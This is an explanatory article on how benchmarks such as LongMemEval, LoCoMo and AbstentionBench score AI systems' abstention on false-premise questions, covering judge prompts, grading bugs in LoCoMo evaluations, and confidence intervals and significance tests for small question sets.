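# Measuring Abstention on False-Premise Questions: How It Is Scored and Why Headline Results Leave It Out

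## What a false-premise question is and what it means to abstain

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmark questions have a known answer, and a response earns credit if it contains that answer. Some benchmarks also include questions with no supportable answer, to test whether a system declines or makes something up. This matters for chat assistants and other systems built on language models (programs that generate text), because they can give a fluent, specific answer even when the question has no supportable one.

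A question is answerable if its answer is in the record available to the system, such as a document or earlier chats, or is otherwise known. An unanswerable question has no supportable answer, whatever the reason. A false-premise question is an unanswerable question that assumes something untrue or something the available record does not support.

A standard example is "How many eyes does the sun have?" Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, use it to give a formal definition. They write a fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, and a question as a triple with one part missing. The question about the sun becomes

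⟨⟨sun, has property, eye⟩, quantity, ?⟩

The complete inner triple is called the "support triple", and a question has a false premise when its support triple is incorrect. "Does the sun have eyes?" is not a false-premise question, because a person can ask it without assuming that the sun has eyes.

Linguists would call the assumption that the sun has eyes a presupposition, a condition that a speaker expects the other party to accept already. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) follow a 1978 paper by Kaplan in holding that the adequate reply to a question with a false presupposition is to deny that presupposition. They also argue that such questions are answerable, since the denial is itself an answer. Whether to call them answerable is partly a choice of words. Either way, "The sun has no eyes" is right, and "The sun has one eye", a language model's reply that Hu and colleagues reproduce,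 is wrong.

Abstention, or declining, means withholding the requested answer because the question cannot be answered. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark assembled from 20 datasets, defines it broadly to include saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty, answering only the part of the question that has an answer, or pointing out what is wrong with the question. In its example, "Leopards don't have wings" is an abstention in reply to "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A reply that names the mistaken assumption is called a premise correction, and it does not need an explicit "I don't know".

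Chat assistants also refuse requests for reasons of safety, policy or copyright, sometimes in the same words ("I can't help with that"). An assistant that refuses to explain how to make a poison may well be able to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore removed the safety questions from one of their sources, CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not comply with. If such questions were included, a stricter safety filter could raise a system's abstention rate without making it any better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

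### Six kinds of case

Kirichenko and colleagues sort their datasets into six kinds of case in which a model should abstain:

| Kind | Why there is no direct answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | No documented, agreed answer exists, and further detail would not help | An unsolved scientific problem |
| Underspecified intent | The question leaves unclear what the user means | A question whose answer varies by country, with no country named |
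| Underspecified context | The accompanying material lacks a detail that the answer needs | A medical question without the patient's details |
| Stale information | Events since the model's training may have changed the answer | A question about current affairs |
| False premise | The question rests on an incorrect statement | The winged leopards |
| Subjective question | The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience | A moral dilemma with no generally accepted choice |

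The kinds matter because the most useful reply differs among them. A vague question calls for a request to clarify, and a stale one for a warning about the date of the system's information. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) made an early case for treating them separately. For that paper, legal experts reviewed 573 unanswerable questions about companies' privacy policies and judged 32% of the relevant ones too vague or ambiguous. Of the relevant, well-formed questions, 95.7% asked for something that a reader could reasonably expect a privacy policy to cover but the policy didn't. Rewording would help with the vague questions, but not with those the policy didn't cover.

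*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) studied 800 unanswerable questions in six languages and drew another useful distinction. Some questions had an answer on the web that the search step had failed to find. Others, including those with false premises, were invalid. Better search would make the first kind answerable, but for a false-premise question it can at most find evidence that the premise is wrong.

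The six kinds overlap, as Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge, and some of their classifications are debatable. They classify the question about the sun's eyes, and others like it, under false premises, one of the kinds that the models they tested persistently struggled with. They classify questions that a given paragraph or research paper does not answer under underspecified context. Later work has still used the scheme. For example, *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same six headings to report on a method for training models to abstain.

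### Earlier datasets

The practice of putting unanswerable questions in tests is older than chat assistants, and three datasets show how it developed. Their original scores are for systems that were replaced long ago, but later benchmarks still use the datasets' methods for constructing questions.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, a reading test in which a system answers from a paragraph of text. Paid crowdworkers wrote the questions. Each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. Otherwise, a system could spot the unanswerable questions by crude methods such as counting shared words. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it and then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940.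 It doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the Act is a plausible wrong answer. For both systems and people, about half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the crowdworkers had in mind.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions to see how crowdworkers had made them unanswerable. In 21%, the crowdworker had swapped one name, number or date for another, such as asking about a fourth assessment report when the paragraph described the third. Another 7% were actually answerable, which shows that people sometimes make mistakes when they label questions "unanswerable".

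Yu and colleagues wanted mistakes that people make sincerely, rather than trick questions that crowdworkers write on purpose, so they took about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Annotators compared each question with its most upvoted comment and recorded any false presupposition that the comment exposed. About a quarter of the questions had one. A typical example is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", to which the commenter replied that it isn't stored at all. This suggests that false premises are common in questions from people trying to learn something, at least on a forum that attracts people who are confused about a topic.

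FalseQA, the dataset of Hu and colleagues, went back to deliberately written questions but added a control. Twenty annotators wrote 2,365 false-premise questions and then changed each one as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became the same request about Bill Gates. A system that had only learned to reject a certain style of question would therefore get the true-premise version wrong. In a small experiment from the same paper, GPT-3 said that tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, but when asked whether tigers lay eggs, it said they do not. The model had the relevant fact but did not apply it to the first question. According to the paper, ChatGPT, which was new at the time, already handled such questions satisfactorily, so this failure is also historical.

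### Two benchmarks of chat memory

In these datasets, the premise is checked against a short text or general knowledge. A chat assistant with a memory can also check a premise against everything the user has told it. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests this setting with 500 questions, each with its own long history of dated chats between a user and an assistant. The system under test receives the chat sessions one by one, then the question. The questions cover five abilities: recalling particular facts, combining facts from several sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with facts that change, and abstaining.

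The team wrote the questions first and then built conversations around them. They listed 164 attributes that a user might have, from pets to commuting habits, and had a language model write background paragraphs about imaginary users. The model then proposed questions and answers based on those paragraphs. Human experts rejected or rewrote most of them, keeping only about 5% of roughly 1,000 candidates per question type. The experts split each answer into "evidence statements", and two language models, one playing the user, produced a chat that revealed the statement in passing. For instance, the simulated user might ask about car insurance rather than announce a new car. Human editors reworked about 70% of these chats. Finally, the team scattered the chats among unrelated sessions, half simulated and half from public chat collections, until the history reached about 115,000 tokens (fragments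 of words) in the smaller version of the benchmark or about 1.5 million in the larger.

The team created the abstention questions by altering 30 questions of the other types so that the history no longer contained an answer. These 30 questions make up 6% of the benchmark.

The other main benchmark, LoCoMo, comes from *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana et al., 2024). It consists of conversations between pairs of simulated people, spread over as many as 32 sessions and corrected by human annotators. *MemMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking the memories of AI agents, counts 1,986 questions on ten conversations. Of these, 446 (22.4%) are "adversarial", meaning unanswerable or misleading by design. *Mem0* (2025), for example, left this category out of its evaluation.

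### The niece, the uncle, and what "false" means

One pair of LongMemEval questions shows how the alteration works. In the chat history, the user mentions having made a lemon blueberry cake for a niece's birthday party. The original question is "What did I bake for my niece's birthday party?", and Hindsight, a memory system with publicly posted results for individual questions, answered it correctly. The altered question is "What did I bake for my uncle's birthday party?" Its history still contains the niece's cake, but no party for an uncle. The reference answer first states that the user never mentioned this, then adds, "You mentioned baking for your niece's birthday party but not your uncle's."

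This is the same kind of name swap as in SQuAD 2.0, and it is hard for the same reason. Any search of the history for baking and birthday parties will bring up the niece's cake, and a careless system will answer as if the cake had been for the uncle's party. Hindsight replied that it had no record of baking for an uncle's party and then described the niece's cake. The judge, a language model that marks responses right or wrong, accepted this.

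Wu and colleagues rightly put "false premise" in quotation marks when they describe the 30 questions. They define the ability under test as recognising questions about information "not mentioned by the user", which is a weaker condition than the premise being false. Rajpurkar and colleagues point to a distinction from research on textual inference between a text entailing a statement, contradicting it, and being neutral about it. Common knowledge contradicts the claim that the sun has eyes, but the chat history is neutral about the uncle's party, because the user may have baked him an apple pie without mentioning it.

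Under AbstentionBench's definitions, the uncle question could just as well be classed as underspecified context, because one more remark from the user would make it answerable. This doesn't apply to the question about the sun's eyes, since the sun has none and no further detail from the user would change that.

Other altered questions in LongMemEval follow the same pattern. One is "How often do I see Dr. Johnson?", when the history mentions only a Dr. Smith. Another is about how long an iPad case took to arrive, when the user never mentioned buying one. At least one comes closer to a real contradiction, because it is about how many engineers the user leads in a new role as Software Engineer Manager, when the user had described the new role as Senior Software Engineer. Hindsight replied that the user leads five engineers as a Senior Software Engineer, correcting the title without mentioning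 the mismatch, and the judge marked the response wrong.

Some benchmarks use the stricter sense. *NeoQA* (2025), a test built on fictional news events, has instructions for writing false-premise questions that require a premise "mutually exclusive" with the evidence. They also require the sentence that contradicts the premise, so every such question comes with the information needed to correct it.

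When the chat history contradicts the premise, the system should deny the premise and supply the correct fact. When the history doesn't mention the event, the system should say it has no record of it, and may add the closest event it does have on record in case the user has mixed up two relatives. A denial would be a new error, because "You did not bake anything for your uncle" has no more support in the history than an invented cake would. Hindsight's logged reasoning treated such a mix-up as likely, but its reply kept to what the history contained and left the user to decide. A grading instruction written for premises like winged leopards, which accepts any reply that rejects the premise, would accept both the flat denial and the careful reply.

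## How a single response is judged to be an abstention

A reader can see that "I have no record of an uncle's party" is an abstention, but a benchmark with hundreds of questions needs a rule that a program can apply to every response. Evaluators have used three methods: searching the response for a set phrase, making the system choose between a wrong answer and "not mentioned", and giving the response to a judge. The same response can pass under one method and fail under another, so an abstention rate means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

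### Searching for a set phrase

LoCoMo scores a response to an adversarial question (category 5 in the data file) as 1 if it contains "no information available" and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) adopts this rule from Maharana et al. The check takes little compute, gives the same result every time and needs no reference answer. Some evaluation software, such as EvalScope's *LoCoMo*, still scores refusals by rule rather than with a judge.

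LoCoMo's rule misses some abstentions and counts some invented answers as abstentions. Hindsight's reply to a LongMemEval question about how often the user sees Dr. Johnson began, "I do not have any information in your memories about seeing a Dr. Johnson." This is an abstention, but the rule would give it 0 because it doesn't contain the set phrase. The rule would give 1 to "There is no information available about the party, but you baked your uncle a lemon cake", even though the cake is invented. Adding more phrases to the list would reduce the first kind of error and increase the second.

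A system also has to know the phrase to score well, so the result partly measures how well it follows instructions. Terranova and colleagues acknowledge that the correct reply is hard to produce without strong instruction-following. In one experiment, they gave a small Llama model the ten utterances most relevant to each question, and it scored 14.3% on category 5. When they added three worked examples to each prompt, the score rose to 71.8%. Each example included an earlier question, the model's response, the correct label and the model's own reflection on how it had done.

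Terranova and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory can help models recognise the limits of their knowledge, but the examples may also have taught the model the expected wording, and a phrase search can't separate the two effects. With GPT-4o mini, the same change lowered the score from 84.3% to 77.6%. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), which extends LoCoMo with a new kind of question, criticises string matching more broadly for confusing what a system remembers with how it writes.

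### Choosing between two options

Forced choice avoids the wording problem by fixing the possible answers. The evaluator gives the system two options, a plausible wrong answer and "not mentioned in the conversation", and the grader only has to check which one the system picked. Earlier work with LoCoMo rephrased the adversarial questions this way. Terranova and colleagues instead gave every type of question the same prompt because they considered that more realistic.

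When a question offers only an answer and "not mentioned" as options, a system that guesses at random is right half the time. If only the adversarial questions come in this form, "not mentioned" is always correct, and a system that always picks it scores 100% without reading the conversation. Offering that option also reveals that the question may have no answer, which real users don't do. *Locomo-Plus* similarly objects to prompts that disclose the task, because a system can adapt to the prompt without remembering anything better.

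Forced choice can also miss fabricated answers. A system given one wrong answer may reject it, even if it would have made up a different one in free text. The same system is therefore likely to score higher on forced choice than on free text, so the two scores shouldn't appear in one ranking.

LoCoMo's multiple-choice formatter had a more basic problem, caused by how the data file stores answers. An ordinary question has its answer in the "answer" field. In EvalScope's sample record, this field holds "7 May 2023", the date a speaker named Caroline went to a support group, and the "adversarial_answer" field is empty. In nearly all category 5 questions, "answer" is empty and "adversarial_answer" holds the plausible wrong answer, or trap answer. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a paper comparing memory benchmarks, counts 444 of the 446 category 5 questions with an empty "answer" field.

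A formatter that reads only the "answer" field therefore cannot supply the wrong option. Depending on how it handles missing fields, it would either crash or give the system a choice between "not mentioned" and a blank. *Add Gemini 2.5 support and robust answer key handling* (codelion, 2025) proposed a fix to LoCoMo's own repository that makes the evaluation code, including the parts for GPT, Claude and Gemini models, accept either field.

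Scores can also vary considerably between runs. In the discussion below that proposal, codelion reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.1% on category 5 (424 of 446), while another user reported 83.4%. The second user's scores were also lower in the other four categories, so the cause was probably something general in the set-up rather than the treatment of abstention. Anyone comparing a new system with Gemini 2.5 Flash on category 5 could still choose between baselines almost 12 points apart.

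### What the empty answer field did to other graders

The empty field causes a worse problem for graders that compare each response with a reference answer. AutoMem's developers, who make a memory system for AI assistants, discovered this after announcing a score of 90.53% on LoCoMo. AutoMem's *We Found Bugs in Our Own Benchmarks (The Real Numbers Are Better)* explains that the evaluator treated the missing answer as an empty string (text with no characters) and checked whether the response contained it. In most programming languages, every text contains the empty string, so every response passed, whether it declined or made something up, and AutoMem scored 100% on category 5.

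The developers then added an optional GPT-4o judge, which accepted 427 of the 446 responses, or 95.7%. The 19 it did not accept lower the score across all 1,986 questions by slightly less than one percentage point. If the judge is off, the evaluator now skips the category and reports "N/A".

It isn't clear, though, that 427 is a count of abstentions. AutoMem calls category 5 "Complex Reasoning", describes its questions as needing inference across the full conversation, and says the judge decides whether a response is reasonable. A judge with that instruction and no reference answer might well accept a trap answer, because trap answers are meant to sound reasonable.

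The corrected post's headline comparison is also flawed. It says that AutoMem beats CORE, a rival system, by about one point on comparable categories (89.27% to 88.24%), but AutoMem's score comes from 233 questions about two conversations. The post's results for the full benchmark imply that AutoMem answered 1,312 of the 1,540 questions in categories 1 to 4 correctly, which is 85.2% and below CORE's score.

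*ATANT v1.1* argues from the empty answers that a correct refusal loses as many points as an invented answer, so published adversarial scores do not measure refusal at all. This is true of a grader that compares responses with the "answer" field and gives no credit when the field is empty, but not of LoCoMo's original phrase rule, which doesn't use a reference answer. AutoMem's evaluator also scored the two kinds of response alike, but it passed both.

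*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) makes a different mistake. It says category 5 questions are answerable because their reference answers are ordinary statements such as "self-care is important", and calls the category "a wordiness test rather than a refusal test". Since almost all of these questions have no stored answer except the trap, those statements are almost certainly the traps. A grader that treats them as correct gives credit for falling into the trap and none for declining. The paper concedes that its system lost to the baseline in this category. With the answer key reversed, that loss could mean the system fell into fewer traps.

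Two other papers handle the field correctly. *MemForest* (2026) points out that the public judge prompt assumes a non-empty reference answer, so it scores the 446 questions separately. It uses a strict prompt about whether the question is answerable and applies it to every system it compares. *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) gives its judge the trap answer but labels it as a trap.

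### Asking a judge

A judge can recognise an abstention in any wording, provided that its instruction describes one properly. LongMemEval's code has a separate instruction for its 30 abstention questions. dr-frmr (2025), in *longmem-gemini-3-pro-full-context*, reproduces it as part of a script for testing models on the benchmark. The procedure has four steps:

1. The script looks for the marker "_abs" in the question's identifier. If it is there, the script uses the abstention instruction instead of the one for ordinary questions.
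2. It sends GPT-4o the question, the system's response and the reference answer, which it relabels as an "explanation" of why the question has no answer.
3. It tells GPT-4o to "answer yes if the model correctly identifies the question as unanswerable". The instruction adds that the response may say that the information is incomplete, or that the record has some other information but not what the user asked for.
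4. It counts the response as a pass if the judge's reply contains "yes".

Because step 3 allows for "some other information", a response that corrects a false premise can count as an abstention even if it never says "I don't know". One example is a response that says the user has mentioned Dr. Smith but not Dr. Johnson.

The judge does not receive the chat history. It receives an explanation of why the question has no answer, and can check the response against that. If the response also makes another claim about the user, the judge cannot check whether that claim is true.

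In AbstentionBench, the judge, by default the small open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, decides only whether the response abstains. A separate label records whether the system should have abstained, and the software logs both, according to the documentation for one implementation of Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark. The same judge can therefore grade responses to answerable questions and catch wrong abstentions. LongMemEval's instruction can't be used this way because it begins by telling the judge that the question is unanswerable.

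Small differences in the judge's instructions can change the result. According to the judge prompt in RecallBench, a program that runs several memory benchmarks, the system should have "indicated that it cannot answer or doesn't have enough information". The prompt leaves out LongMemEval's allowance for responses that offer other information, so "You see Dr. Smith, not Dr. Johnson" passes easily under LongMemEval's instruction but is harder to judge under RecallBench's. RecallBench's prompt also ends with a question about whether the response "correctly answer[s] the question", which is confusing when the question has no answer.

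A judge can give different verdicts on the same response, and AutoMem warns that the plain name "gpt-4o" refers to whichever version OpenAI currently supplies. The LongMemEval judge uses a fixed version from August 2024, which at least keeps the model constant. If the call to the judge fails, dr-frmr's script checks whether the response contains the reference answer word for word. For an abstention question, the reference answer is a short explanation that hardly any system would reproduce exactly. Nearly every correct abstention would therefore fail this check, whereas AutoMem's string match passed everything.

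### How often the judge is wrong

To test LongMemEval's judge, Wu and colleagues took 30 questions of each type, collected responses from GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. On the abstention questions, the judge agreed with the experts on 29 of 30 GPT-4o responses and 27 of 30 Llama responses.

The judge and the experts agreed on 56 of 60 abstention responses (93%) and on 354 of 360 responses for the other six types together (98%). Wu and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on abstention to the responses being open-ended. This is plausible, but the difference is uncertain because it rests on four disagreements. The published figures also do not show whether the judge passed responses that the experts failed or the reverse, which anyone correcting an abstention rate for judge error would need to know.

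AbstentionBench needs an automatic judge because it tests 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which produces far too many responses for people to grade. A small judge is inexpensive to run at that scale, and deciding whether a response abstains should be easier than deciding whether an answer is correct. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the benchmark's judge as quality-verified, but a judge that performs well on average may still do badly on one kind of question. For example, the response "Leopards don't have wings" counts as an abstention under the benchmark's definition, but a judge that relies mainly on expressions of uncertainty would miss it.

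Agreement on ordinary responses can also hide a judge's weaknesses, because many of those responses are easy to grade. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) tested the GPT-4o mini judge that published evaluations use on harder cases. Penfield Labs generated a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions in LoCoMo's other four categories, and the judge accepted 62.8% of them. It rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague answers that identified the topic and got none of the details.

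Penfield Labs did not include abstention questions, so these figures don't apply to them, but the method would be easy to adapt. An evaluator could write some responses that begin with "I'm not certain" and then give the trap answer, and others that correct the premise without expressing doubt, then count how many the judge gets wrong. Wu and colleagues' check used whatever responses the two models produced, so it may have contained few cases like these.

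### Dr. Johnson and the Software Engineer Manager

One of Hindsight's responses shows how a judge applies the distinction. Hindsight responds that it has no information about a Dr. Johnson, then adds that the user has mentioned seeing Dr. Smith, a therapist, every two weeks. According to the reference answer, the information is not enough, and the user mentioned Dr. Smith but not Dr. Johnson. The judge passes the response because it includes both points.

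But the added detail is probably out of date. Hindsight's stored memories include a statement from 21 May that the sessions are every two weeks and another from 24 May that they are weekly. The question was adapted from a type that tests whether a system keeps up with changes, where the later statement is normally treated as correct. Hindsight considered both statements, according to its log, and chose the earlier one as the more direct quotation from the user. This doesn't affect the verdict, because the reference answer doesn't include how often the user sees Dr. Smith.

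Hindsight answers the Software Engineer Manager question by giving five engineers under the true title of Senior Software Engineer. This is a silent repair, because it answers a corrected version of the question without telling the user that anything was wrong. The judge fails the response for giving a specific number when the reference answer is that the information is insufficient.

Even with the title in the question corrected, Hindsight's answer of "five" is doubtful, because the question is about when the user had just started and Hindsight used the later of two counts. According to its stored memories, the user clarified on 25 May that the team had four engineers and spoke of five on 27 May. The answer doesn't warn the user that the title was wrong or that the record contains two different counts.

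In dr-frmr's test, Gemini 3 Pro answered the same questions with each question's entire chat history in the prompt. The table shows Gemini's responses beside Hindsight's. The judge scored the two sets in separate runs, but its verdicts follow the same pattern in both.

| Question is about | System | Does the response point out the mismatch? | Does it answer the question as if repaired? | Verdict |
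|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to Dr. Johnson | Hindsight | Yes | No, it reports visits to Dr. Smith separately | Pass |
| Visits to Dr. Johnson | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | No, it reports visits to Dr. Smith separately | Pass |
| Table tennis with friends | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | No, it reports tennis separately | Pass |
| Time in a Shinjuku apartment | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Yes, "approximately seven months" | Fail |
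| Team as Software Engineer Manager | Gemini 3 Pro | Only in a parenthesis | Yes, four engineers, later five | Fail |
| Team as Software Engineer Manager | Hindsight | No | Yes, five engineers | Fail |

The Shinjuku response is the hardest to classify. Gemini's response begins with the correction that there seems to be a mix-up and that the user lives in Harajuku, not Shinjuku, having moved there in March. It ends with the answer that the user has been living in "your current apartment" for about seven months. The judge's whole explanation is "No". But the response explicitly identifies the mistaken assumption, which makes it a premise correction and therefore an abstention by AbstentionBench's definition. It differs from the table tennis response mainly in its last sentence, which gives a direct answer instead of leaving the user to draw the conclusion.

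The judge's verdict has some basis, because the history never mentions Shinjuku. The user might have moved there since the last chat, and "seven months" would then be wrong. But Gemini made its correction openly, so the user could see exactly which apartment it meant and correct it if necessary. The judge treated this as the same mistake as Hindsight's "five engineers" answer, which corrected the premise without telling the user.

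### Whether these responses should score alike

When a judge can only pass or fail a response, the most defensible criterion is whether the response points out the problem to the user. A plain "I have no record of that" passes, as does a premise correction, whether alone or followed by a clearly labelled answer about the true case. A silent repair, which answers about the true case without mentioning the false premise, fails because the user may go on believing the premise and may not realise that the system has answered a different question.

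When a question gives a different job title from the one the user mentioned earlier, the system often can't tell whether the user made a slip, is confused, or has a new title that the system hasn't been told about. A few extra words in the answer ("as Senior Software Engineer, the role you told me about") would cover all three cases. A remark about titles would be pedantic if the user only made a slip and wanted an accurate team size, since people silently repair each other's slips all the time.

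A premise correction is more useful than a plain abstention. "I don't know how often you see Dr. Johnson" is true, but it leaves open whether the record lacks the doctor or only the frequency. The better response corrects the premise by mentioning Dr. Smith. LongMemEval gives both responses full marks, which is reasonable for a test of whether a system declines, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

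Some evaluators use more than two grades. *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* uses a scale from 0 to 3. For category 5, a response gets 0 if it gives the trap answer as true and 1 if it is uncertain but doesn't clearly reject the premise. It can score higher by correctly identifying that the information may not be available. This scale separates hedged responses from confident falsehoods, which a pass-or-fail judge could grade the same. It works less well when the record simply doesn't mention the premise. The ideal reply about the uncle's party neither accepts nor rejects the party, so a judge that focuses on "reject the premise" could give it a 1.

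BullshitBench, which tests whether models challenge nonsensical questions, grades responses as clear pushback, partial challenge or accepted nonsense. A partial challenge notices a problem but still goes along with the bad premise. Gemini's parenthesis about the job title would fit this grade fairly well. Hindsight's silent correction is hard to place because it neither challenges the false title nor accepts it. The grades work best for questions that have no similar but sensible version, whereas LongMemEval's altered questions nearly always have one, the original question.

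More grades also bring more borderline cases for the judge, and the evaluator must decide how much credit to give a partial challenge. If it counts as half a pass, a system that hedges on all 30 questions gets the same average as one that properly declines 15 and invents answers to the other 15, although the two would behave very differently with a real user. An evaluator can avoid this by recording the type of each response (declined, corrected, silently repaired or accepted the premise) and deciding afterwards which types count as passes. Another evaluator can then count different types as passes and recalculate the abstention rate without running the judge again.

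## What "25 of 30 declined" means

Once every response has a verdict, the evaluator counts the passes. Suppose a system passes 25 of LongMemEval's 30 abstention questions. Read literally, this means it declined to answer 25 questions that had no supportable answer and gave an unsupported answer to the other five. Its abstention rate is 25/30, or 83.3%.

The count covers only questions that the system should decline, so a system that declined everything would score 30 of 30. It also comes from one small set of questions, usually run once. Readers mostly want to know something more general, such as how often the system would decline other questions of this kind, or whether it is worse than a system that declined 29.

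### The range of rates consistent with 25 of 30

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection of possible questions. The true abstention rate is then the share of the whole collection that the system would decline, and 83.3% is an estimate of it. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate. If evaluators repeated the test many times with newly sampled questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

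The Wilson interval suits small samples well. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 25 of 30, p is 0.8333 and z²/n is 0.128, which gives

( 0.8974 ± 0.1479 ) / 1.128 = 0.664 and 0.927

So the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. The system would give an unsupported answer to one in three such questions at the low end of that range, and to about one in fourteen at the high end.

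The formula gives the range of true rates for which a count of 25 out of 30 is within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. If the true rate were 66.4%, the system would decline 19.9 of 30 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. A count of 25 is 1.96 standard deviations above that average, so 66.4% is the lowest rate in the interval.

A more familiar interval takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With 30 questions and a rate near 100%, the approximation is poor:

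| Result | Rate | Familiar interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 30 | 83.3% | 70.0% to 96.7% | 66.4% to 92.7% |
| 29 of 30 | 96.7% | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| 424 of 446 | 95.1% | 93.1% to 97.1% | 92.6% to 96.7% |

For 29 of 30, the familiar interval goes above 100%. For 30 of 30, it has no width, which would mean that a perfect score on 30 questions proves the system never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked how often such intervals contain the true rate by simulating 80,000 sets of results, each with 3 to 100 questions and a known true rate. Even with 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval stayed close to its target at every size.

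Bowyer and colleagues also argue that evaluators should treat each sub-task of a large benchmark separately, because questions from different sub-tasks are not drawn from the same collection. The sample size for LongMemEval's abstention rate is therefore 30, even though the benchmark has 500 questions.

Even a correct interval accounts only for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. LongMemEval's 30 altered questions weren't a random sample from a larger set, so the interval is best read as a range for questions made the same way. Real users who misremember their own lives may ask harder or easier questions, and no formula applied to these 30 results can correct for that difference.

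### A perfect score and the rule of three

A score of 30 of 30 gives a Wilson interval of 88.6% to 100%. The rule of three is a quick way to get nearly the same answer. If an event doesn't occur in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, so with no misses in 30 questions, the true miss rate is probably below 3/30, or 10%.

The rule follows from the chance of a perfect score. If the system misses a share m of such questions, it gets all 30 right with probability (1 − m)³⁰. That probability falls to 5% when m is about 9.5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n for any reasonably large n. The Wilson limit is slightly higher, mainly because a two-sided interval allows for error in both directions.

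A system that gives an unsupported answer to one in twenty false-premise questions still has a 21% chance of scoring 30 of 30. An evaluator would need about 300 questions without an unsupported answer to conclude that the system gives them on fewer than one in a hundred.

### Comparing 25 with 29

Suppose a second system declines 29 of the 30. The two systems' Wilson intervals overlap between 83.3% and 92.7%, but a test designed for comparisons is a better guide than overlap, which is crude. Such tests usually produce a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

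Fisher's exact test uses only the two counts. The systems made six misses between them in 60 responses. If they were equally good, those misses would split five to one or six to none, in either direction, about 19% of the time by chance (p = 0.19). Bowyer and colleagues warn that this test is overly conservative with small samples and too often fails to detect a real difference.

Fisher's test also treats the two sets of responses as unrelated. When both systems have answered the same questions, McNemar's test makes better use of the results by looking only at the questions on which the verdicts differ. Suppose the second system's one miss is on a question that the first system also missed. Then exactly four verdicts differ, and all four favour the second system. If the systems were equally good, each of those four questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss.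 The chance of four tosses all landing the same way is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

If instead the first system declined the question the second one missed, their verdicts differ on six questions, split five to one, which gives p = 0.22. The totals are 25 and 29 in both cases, so a reader can run this test only if the developers publish the verdicts for each question.

In a single run, no model could do significantly better than 25 of 30 by McNemar's test. A model that declined all 30 would differ on five questions, all in its favour, giving a p-value of 0.0625. Fisher's test gives 0.052 for the same comparison. For McNemar's p-value to fall below 0.05, at least six verdicts must differ, all in one direction.

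#### Where the choice of test changes the answer

Miller recommends a different paired comparison, which averages the differences in score on each question and calculates a standard error from their spread. In the case where four verdicts differ, the average difference is 13.3 points and the standard error is 6.3 points. The 95% interval is 1.0 to 25.7 points, which excludes zero, so the difference counts as significant (p of about 0.035). McNemar's exact test on the same 30 pairs gives a p of 0.125.

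The exact test is safer here. Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem and is meant for benchmarks with many questions. Based on one worked example, Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks. With 30 questions, the standard error depends on just four nonzero differences. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on the central limit theorem were also too narrow in paired comparisons with few questions.

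However, a p-value of 0.125 or 0.19 doesn't show that the systems are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison, which estimates the probability that one system's true rate is higher. If every true rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand and the two sets of results are treated as independent, 25 and 29 of 30 give a probability of about 95% that the second system is better. The second is therefore the better choice for someone who must pick one with no other evidence. But these results don't justify a developer announcing an improvement, especially after trying several versions and reporting the best.

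### How many questions would settle it

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size. For the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the true difference between the systems, and V is the variance of the difference in their scores on a single question. For true rates of 83% and 93%, d is 0.10. If the systems answer separate sets of questions, V is 0.83 × 0.17 + 0.93 × 0.07, or 0.206, and each system needs about 162 questions.

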